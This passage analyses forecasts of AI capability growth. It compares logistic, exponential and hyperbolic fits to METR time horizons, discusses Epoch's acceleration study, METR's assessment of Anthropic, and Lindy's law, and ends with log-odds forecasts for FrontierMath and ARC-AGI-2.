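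They did not state the ceiling, but it should be twice the horizon at the inflection date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's horizons at the time as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. (Kwa and colleagues' paper gives 110 minutes for o3.) The inflection date falls between the releases of o3 in April and Grok 4 in July. The record was then about 100 minutes, so the ceiling should be a little under three and a half hours.

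The published error supports this estimate. A logistic curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 208 minutes and an early doubling time of 89 days has a mean squared error of 27.4 on METR's original values, close to the 27.37 that Ge and colleagues report. Their curve would reach 97% of its ceiling in late August 2026 and 99% in January 2027.

The ceiling is higher on the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, where GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes instead of 137. Doubling the new values for o3 and GPT-5 gives a ceiling of roughly 4 to 7 hours.

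### Why the two fits disagree

Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, measured in minutes. The table shows how this difference affects the logistic curve with the 208-minute ceiling.

| Model | Released | METR's original value | Logistic curve | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
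| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 2 seconds | 10,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 9 seconds | 1,200 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 22 seconds | 5 minutes | 14 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 84 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 129 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | 163 minutes | 1 minute | 1.0 |

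The curve is off by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-2, but that gap is only two seconds, which adds almost nothing to a sum of squared errors measured in minutes. The five models released in 2025 account for three-quarters of that sum, so the fit mainly describes 2025, and the first four years hardly influence it. If the errors were measured on a log scale, GPT-2's would be by far the largest in the table.

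METR's error is usually a factor of 2, which amounts to a few seconds for GPT-2 and more than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a logarithmic scale suits the data better.

Even in minutes, the low ceiling fits the data only slightly better than a higher ceiling or none. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 208 minutes has a root-mean-square error of 5.2 minutes across the 15 values. Doubling the ceiling to 416 minutes and refitting the rest of the curve raises the error to 7.3 minutes and moves the inflection point to January 2026. An exponential fitted in minutes, which has no ceiling, has an error of 9.4 minutes. These differences of two to four minutes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the 2025 horizons.

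### The growth rate before and after June 2025

The doubling time of a logistic curve should be twice as long at the inflection point as at the start, but METR's original values show no such change. The horizon doubled about every 200 days both from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The results fit Ge and colleagues' claim better if the test starts in 2024, when developers began training models to reason step by step before answering. The horizon rose from 18 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 127 days. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time was 266 days, or 2.1 times as long, as one would expect around an inflection point.

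But this slowdown depends on which model comes last in the series. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With Opus 4.5 as the endpoint, the doubling time after o3 is 134 days, almost the same as before. METR had published that horizon estimate by December 2025, about two months before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues do not discuss it.

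Adding Opus 4.5 to the data also removes the evidence for a ceiling of three and a half hours. An exponential then fits the 16 values about as well as a logistic curve with a ceiling of ten hours, with squared errors that differ by less than 2%.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 is too uncertain to prove that growth had continued at the old pace, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main contributors to the original study, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The lower value is almost exactly the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' curve. But the same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its low value is not good evidence of a slowdown either.

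Another METR measure did appear to level off in 2025. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 20 minutes before GPT-5 and 25 minutes with it. Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, which The Decoder describes as about the same as older models. This could mean that longer tasks were becoming possible but not reliable. However, METR warns that the 80% and 50% horizons are not independent. Both come from a curve with only two parameters, so a model that does better on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. The pause was also short. METR first estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 63 minutes.

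### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They divide a model's ability into two parts, the base ability it gets mostly from training on large amounts of text and the reasoning ability that developers add afterwards. The horizon of a model released on date d is

h(d) = γ1·B(d)·(1 + γ2·R(d))

where B is base ability, R is reasoning ability, and γ1 and γ2 set their scale. In the main version, B and R are both logistic curves. For a model without reasoning, R is zero and only base ability counts. The parts multiply because, in the researchers' view, reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong base model much more useful.

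They fitted this model to the results on individual tasks instead of METR's horizons. Base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth continued after 2024 because reasoning took over as base ability slowed, and growth will end unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

These dates conflict with the claim that the horizon's inflection point had already passed. On the single logistic curve, the horizon grows fastest in June 2025, but in the two-part model, the component driving growth reaches its inflection point a year later. According to the preprint, the two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. Someone who accepted the two-part model in February would therefore have expected several more months of nearly exponential growth.

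Base ability and reasoning are also hard to separate. The last model in the data that clearly lacks reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, can run with or without it. After that, METR measured only the product of base ability and reasoning, so faster growth in one can offset slower growth in the other. The inflection point for base ability comes within a month of the last clear observation of it, the same pattern as in Sandberg and colleagues' simulations. The inflection point for reasoning is more than six months after the last data point.

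### The theorem on products of logistic curves

The preprint includes a theorem about technologies that improve one after another. The theorem describes the product of several logistic curves that are identical except for their evenly spaced inflection points. This product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last one.

Growth slows in steps as the factors level off. If three factors grow exponentially at the same rate, their product at first grows three times as fast as any one of them. When the first factor levels off, the product's growth rate falls to twice that of a single factor, and when the second does, it falls to the rate of one. The doubling time therefore rises from 1 unit to 1.5 and then to 3 before growth ends. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the base of the exponential shrinks during this phase, but they also describe progress as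 exponential until the final inflection point.

The theorem does not explain the growth METR observed after 2024. On a logarithmic axis, a product of such curves bends downward throughout, so its doubling time can never shorten. But the doubling time in METR's series did shorten between mid-2024 and o3, even though base ability was supposedly levelling off.

The two-part model can reproduce this faster growth because its formula has a 1 in the bracket, which is absent from the theorem. The bracket stays close to 1 while reasoning adds little. Once reasoning becomes important, the bracket grows and can speed up the growth of the whole product. New technologies that begin from almost nothing can sustain exponential growth in this way, but only if each arrives at about the right time and is large enough. The theorem does not show that new technologies will meet these conditions, or that METR's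 series grew for this reason.

### Comparing the errors

Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of five curves on METR's time horizons. The table also lists the square root of each error, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | Success on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
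| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, spline parts | Success on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | Success on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve's error is 12 times smaller than that of METR's exponential, but it is the only one of the five curves that was fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fair, because the curves had different targets and numbers of parameters and all were judged in-sample.

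An exponential fitted in minutes has a mean squared error of about 89, so the choice of target accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between METR's exponential and the logistic curve. The logistic curve's extra parameter explains part of the rest.

The last row shows the same problem. The two-part model with exponential parts becomes a plain exponential if reasoning adds nothing, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to success on tasks, and a curve can fit task success well while missing the latest horizons by many minutes.

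The three versions of the two-part model are easier to compare with one another because they were all fitted to the same task results. Ge and colleagues conclude from them that logistic growth is more plausible than exponential growth within their framework. But they compare the versions by an error measure that none of them was fitted to minimise. It would be more natural to compare how likely each version makes the task results, and better still to compare how well each predicts results for AI models left out of the fit.

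### What METR measured next

The table compares METR's values for later models with two forecasts, as an out-of-sample test. The first forecast is Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve. The second is an exponential that starts from o3's 110 minutes and doubles every 207 days, as in Kwa and colleagues' paper. All figures in the table are in hours.

| Model | Time | Logistic curve | Exponential | METR's value |
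|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 | 4.9 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 3.2 | about 6 | about 16 or more |

Both forecasts were too low, but the logistic curve was further off each time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, while the logistic forecast was 3 hours. Part of the gap exists because METR changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%. Raising the logistic forecast by the same percentage gives 4.7 hours, still slightly below the interval.

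Opus 4.6 also fails the growth-rate test for an inflection point. Lee puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 3 hours, so the horizon doubled twice in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6 were at 5 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be about 250 days, well short of the 400 days expected at the inflection point of a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 200 days. But 250 days is about twice the doubling time of 127 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, so Opus 4.6 alone does not quite exclude a slowdown of the reasoning wave.

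Mythos Preview makes that explanation harder to defend. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says the model reaches roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR considers its measurements noisy. Even half that would be more than twice the 3.5-hour ceiling and above the 4-to-7-hour range from the newer suite.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. This counts every task it solved at least once, and METR gives each model several attempts. With eight independent attempts per task, a model that succeeded on only 15% of attempts would still solve about 14 of the tasks at least once, so the raw count is less decisive than it may look. Opus 4.6 solved four of the tasks reliably, which is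 better evidence of a long horizon.

Lee also warns that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to show what the best models could not do. This is a much bigger problem for measuring the speed of growth than for checking a low ceiling. Researchers can reject a ceiling of three and a half hours if they know the horizon is clearly longer, but they need to know how much longer to establish that growth has accelerated.

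METR replaced its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The older chart had shown time horizons doubling about every four months.

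The two-part model's forecast falls below METR's exponential from July 2026, so continued exponential growth in November is evidence against the model, at least for the capabilities METR could measure well. But after only four months, a curve that had just begun to bend would be hard to tell from an exponential.

METR also tested work that requires more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests that one reason for the gap may be that developers can train models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, when a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. These results show that the models' ability was low, but not that it had reached a plateau. To find a plateau in judgement, METR would have to repeat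 the tests on later models and see their scores stop rising.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related criticism using data on real research work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of tasks at OpenAI that models completed with 80% success grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of all research work. It does not support an inflection point in 2025, because growth slower than a forecast can still be exponential, and the comparison covers only a few months.

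### The case for a plateau after the new data

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said that new breakthroughs could sustain it. They presented their own analysis as an alternative that deserved equal consideration.

The paper's claim became stronger between its two versions. The preprint's title was a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, while the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new abstract repeats that the inflection point "has already passed" and mentions no new models or revised date. The stated aim is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the abstract adds a call for better ways to evaluate them. A fragile forecast may still be right, so the new title claims more than this aim requires.

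The condition about breakthroughs makes the two-part model hard to refute, as a similar condition did with Jin and colleagues' 2040 forecast. Ge and colleagues do specify that a breakthrough would have to improve models about as much as reasoning did, but they leave it to other experts to say whether one is coming. They also give no way to recognise a breakthrough apart from the growth it produces.

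Ge and colleagues are still right that extending an exponential fitted to METR's whole series assumes another technology will take over whenever one source of growth runs out. The series combines years when developers mainly enlarged their models with years when they also trained them to reason. The exponential's good fit does not show that either source of growth will last.

The limits on scaling reinforcement learning are a concrete reason to expect growth in time horizons to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than a developer's total computing budget while it is only a small share of that budget. Once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the whole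 budget. This argument predicts a return to slower growth, which can continue for years without a ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten put Ge and colleagues' paper first in its list of mistaken forecasts of levelling off. The blog proposes that anyone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the current trend began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But if the change of pace in 2024 started a new trend, which was about two years old in 2026, the chance that it ends within another two years rises to 50%. The rule estimates the chance of any change in the trend, including an acceleration, so it cannot give the probability of a plateau.

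## Whether the same data show acceleration

Ge and colleagues looked for a slowdown in METR's time horizons. Other researchers have fitted curves to the same horizons and concluded that progress has sped up. They claim that growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most systematic of these comparisons. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves are listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth.

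| Curve | Formula | Can growth slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two straight lines | Yes |
| Line with at most one break | One or two straight pieces | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct), c > 0 | No |
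| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | No |

In METR's data, y is the logarithm of the time horizon. The straight line therefore represents exponential growth in the horizon, the exponential represents a doubling rate that grows exponentially, and the hyperbola represents a horizon that becomes infinite at date t0.

None of the eight curves in Epoch's comparison has a ceiling. Leaving out a logistic curve in hours probably matters little. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve bends downward throughout, so its closest fit to data that bend upward is a nearly straight line, which requires a very high ceiling. But an S-curve fitted to the logarithm of hours speeds up before it slows down, and the comparison cannot rule out that progress is on the early part of such a curve.

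Epoch tested the curves out of sample, which Ge and colleagues had too few models to do. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until it ran out of models. For the other measures, the first cutoff was between June 2024 and January 2025. Epoch recorded errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

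The paper also repeated the exercise with four versions of each data set. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two converted the records to daily values, one in a way that keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions, so selecting record-setting models does not explain them.

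Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once, around 2024, and has been steady since, while a hyperbola describes progress that keeps speeding up. For any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecast for 2030 depends on which description is right, and we can't tell much about that from prediction errors over six months.

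Epoch's out-of-sample test hid the later models from each fit, but its analysts already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to plan a second trend line. The test therefore shows that the split describes the period well, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have used the split to predict the acceleration.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch warns that progress on other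 kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### One picture on two axes

The agreement of three measures out of four is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the ECI and METR's horizon are nearly the same measure plotted on different scales. Epoch's formula for a benchmark score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula for success on a task has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task in place of difficulty. The ECI chart therefore rises gently and the chart of horizons in hours rises steeply, though both show the same history.

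Progress still looks very different on the two axes. Measured in hours, Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under five and Opus 4.6 about twelve, a larger gain than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the gain was ordinary for a new version. Few people would say that one version of Claude achieved more than everything before it, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm, but the choice of axis is a judgement that no measurement can settle.

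The ECI also has no natural units. Epoch's formula puts scores of 27% and 50% one unit of capability apart on a benchmark with α = 1, and scores of 50% and 88% two units apart. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores just as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, but detecting acceleration requires comparing the gaps between them, so the result depends partly on the formula.

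The measures may also share a distortion. Around 2024, researchers began publishing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training reasoning models in. These benchmarks separate models more sharply, on average, than the older ones. METR's suite has a similar division between its shortest tasks, which are single actions, and its longer ones, which require many correct steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 97%, its score on single steps rises by two points, but its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 54%. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the change in what researchers were testing.

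One known flaw in METR's time axis works in the opposite direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which should have slowed growth above 30 minutes, but METR's horizons doubled faster as they passed that point. The size of the 2024 acceleration is therefore uncertain, but an uneven time axis alone is unlikely to have created it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

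A claim of more recent acceleration comes from inside a single company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers used internal data and interviews to estimate how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

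The main number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the broader claim that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on "well-specified tasks" as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This range presumably reflects doubts that the confidence interval leaves out, such as whether the index measures the right thing.

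The estimate depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are added. However, outsiders cannot test those models, and the last few points of a series are the most likely to mislead.

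METR says the factor could also be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than in those years, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference, and guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks while mathematics drives the top of Epoch's.

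METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they attribute perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though they call that share uncertain. They give little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

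Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues instead that Anthropic sped up largely because it was catching up with the leading developers. If so, the field as a whole may not have accelerated. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up training compute faster.

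Readers cannot judge between these explanations because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely partly on trust in METR when they use the published figure of 1.9.

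METR also looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data that would hold back progress over the next twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it is not confident in this finding. Even if the finding is correct, progress could still level off after those twelve months.

### A singularity from the same points

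The acceleration claims so far give no date for anything. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 derived one from METR's horizons up to GPT-5. He fitted the curve

H = C / (tS − t)^q

on which the horizon H becomes infinite at date tS, and q sets how abruptly it gets there. The date depended on q:

| q | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
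| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Valentin2026 considered only values up to 3 plausible, by analogy with physical systems and because he expected the infinite horizon to come soon after models could do month-long tasks. He took an infinite horizon to mean that AI could do any task a professional software engineer does, which is less than a runaway superintelligence.

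With q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. But another user, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both by their errors on the horizons. gjm repeats the comparison in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than* with both curves fitted the same way. The original exponential had a total error of 1.29, against 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When the exponential was also fitted to the horizons, its error fell to 0.11. With both curves fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola again did much worse. Valentin2026 acknowledged the mistake and added a correction to his post.

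In the original results, the fit kept improving as q rose, up to about 40. The curve's proportional growth rate is q/(tS − t), and in the table each increase of 1 in q delays tS by about 196 days. As both increase together, the growth rate becomes nearly constant and the hyperbola approaches an exponential with a doubling time of about 136 days. For q = 40, the same spacing would put the date of an infinite horizon around 2046. By the post's own measure of fit, a near-exponential curve fit the data best, and the early dates came from the author's limit on q.

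Ge and colleagues' case for a plateau in 2025 had the same mismatch between raw values and logarithms in its comparison with METR's exponential. Although the two analyses used largely the same AI models, the mismatch seemed to favour a singularity by November 2026 in one and an inflection point that had already passed in the other. In his own post, gjm also fits a sigmoid and a double exponential. Both follow the points about as closely as the exponential does, but the sigmoid then predicts much slower growth and the double exponential much faster growth.

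Todd reports that many people expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually. Their grounds are theoretical: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. They could be right even if the data don't show a hyperbola yet.

A different definition of the horizon gives a steeper trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The paper's author expected models to reach human level around 2026 or 2027. The proposed horizon is the task length at which the model's falling success curve crosses the human one. When the model's curve becomes as flat as the human curve, the crossing point goes to infinity, even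 if the model still fails many long tasks. An infinite horizon would mean that the model had overtaken the human testers, not that its ability had no limit. In a discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author defended a hyperbolic trend for this horizon but accepted that METR's fixed-percentage horizons probably grow exponentially.

One merit of predicting a singularity date is that the prediction can be proved wrong. All three dates that Valentin2026 thought plausible have passed, and METR still found tasks in November 2026 that models could not do. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey values the log-periodic power law, the bubble formula that Jin and colleagues tried on their counts of AI systems, for the same reason. If its critical date passes without the predicted change, the model has failed, and its user cannot simply adjust a parameter.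 Runchey did not fit it to METR's horizons, because he considers the series too short to estimate seven parameters.

### Horizons on real research work

All these curves describe performance on tests. Naam uses records of actual research inside AI companies to argue that the tests greatly overstate what models can do, and that the gap is widening. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

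Part of this gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three or four, which messier instructions and tools could plausibly explain. Naam also points out that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The claim that real horizons are growing more slowly matters more for a levelling-off date.

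OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updates the company's figures and gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The lower half of the table shows the results of applying METR's formula to these rates, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
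| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, while the implied 80% horizon takes about 19 months to double. The 80% values are rough because they lie far below the two ranges in the data, but October's matches Naam's. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Progress in these data would therefore look slow to someone who needs reliable results and fast to someone who can check the results and try again, but neither would see growth coming to an end.

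Changes in the mix of tasks could distort both trends. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Success rates for tasks of a given length will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to choose tasks that suit the agents.

In his earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, called the case coherent but dependent on many assumptions, and doubted that the answer matters much in practice when AI is improving so rapidly anyway. Naam also expects very rapid progress, and his argument against runaway acceleration does not support forecasts of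 a plateau.

### Lindy's law

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander forecasts without fitting a curve by using Lindy's law, the rule that an unexplained trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A passer-by who knows nothing else should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

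To get a probability from this rule, assume that the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. Seven years have passed. If the trend ends within two more years, its total life is less than nine years, and the observer has arrived after more than 7/9 of it. The chance of arriving that late is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

In general, a trend of age a ends within the next s years with probability s/(a + s). By this formula, the chance is 86% for the recent geyser and about one in 900 million for the other.

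The assumption is equivalent to a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, under which the chance that the total lifetime exceeds T years is 7/T. Alexander says he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI, and the forecast depends on the exponent. With exponent 1, the median remaining life is seven years but the mean is infinite. The exponent has to be 2 for the mean remaining life to be seven years, which is what "on average" could mean. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

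Even with exponent 1, the rule gives a wide range of dates. For a seven-year trend, the central 90% range for its end runs from about four months to 133 years from now. The rule predicts that younger trends will end sooner. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress changed pace in October 2025, the new trend was one year old in October 2026, and the rule gives it a 67% chance of changing again within two years of that date.

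The rule fits best when an observer does not know whether a process is durable or fragile, since long survival is then evidence that it is durable. It fails for a person aged 90, who should not expect another 90 years, because people age and their usual lifespan is known. It also fails for a radioactive atom, which does not age, so the time it has survived does not help predict how long it will last. An epidemic that is using up its susceptible people gets closer to its end with every week of growth, which is the reverse of what the rule assumes.

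The moment of observation may not be random either. People started to ask how long METR's trend would last after METR published a chart of it, and a trend has to run for some years before anyone can chart it. This rules out very early observations and makes it somewhat more likely that people are observing the trend late in its course.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a broader objection to extending any trend without knowing its cause. A driver who presses the accelerator does not expect the car to exceed the speed of light, because they know what limits a car. Alexander largely agrees. He restricts the rule to "true ignorance" and says the best forecast comes from understanding the process. AI forecasters are not entirely ignorant, since they know what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them. They know much less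 about how long researchers will keep finding new training methods, so a rule based on age alone may be a reasonable starting point for that part of the forecast.

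## Benchmarks with a known maximum score

Most of the failed forecasts so far involved an unknown ceiling. For benchmark scores the ceiling is 100%, which leaves only the growth rate and the date of the midpoint to estimate. Benchmarks should therefore be the easiest case in AI for using this method to date the end of growth.

### Forecasting with log-odds

Setting the ceiling to 1 and rearranging the logistic equation gives

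ln(y / (1 − y)) = r(t − t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is −2.94 at 5%, 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. On this scale the S-curve is a straight line with slope r. Two dated scores are enough to draw the line, which the forecaster can extend to any higher score.

The table applies this to two benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

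| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 5% in July 2025 | 3.0% in May 2025 |
| Its log-odds | −2.94 | −3.48 |
| Second score | 48% in May 2026 | 84.6% in February 2026 |
| Its log-odds | −0.08 | 1.70 |
| Rise in log-odds per month | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Target score and its log-odds | 97.6% (3.71) | 95% (2.94) |
| Forecast date for the target | June 2027 | April 2026 |
| Date of the reported score | September 2026 | September 2026 |

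The Tier 4 forecast was about nine months late and the ARC-AGI-2 forecast about five months early. After the second score, Tier 4 took four months to reach the target instead of the predicted 13, and ARC-AGI-2 took seven months instead of the predicted two. Each forecast was wrong about the remaining wait by a factor of about three.

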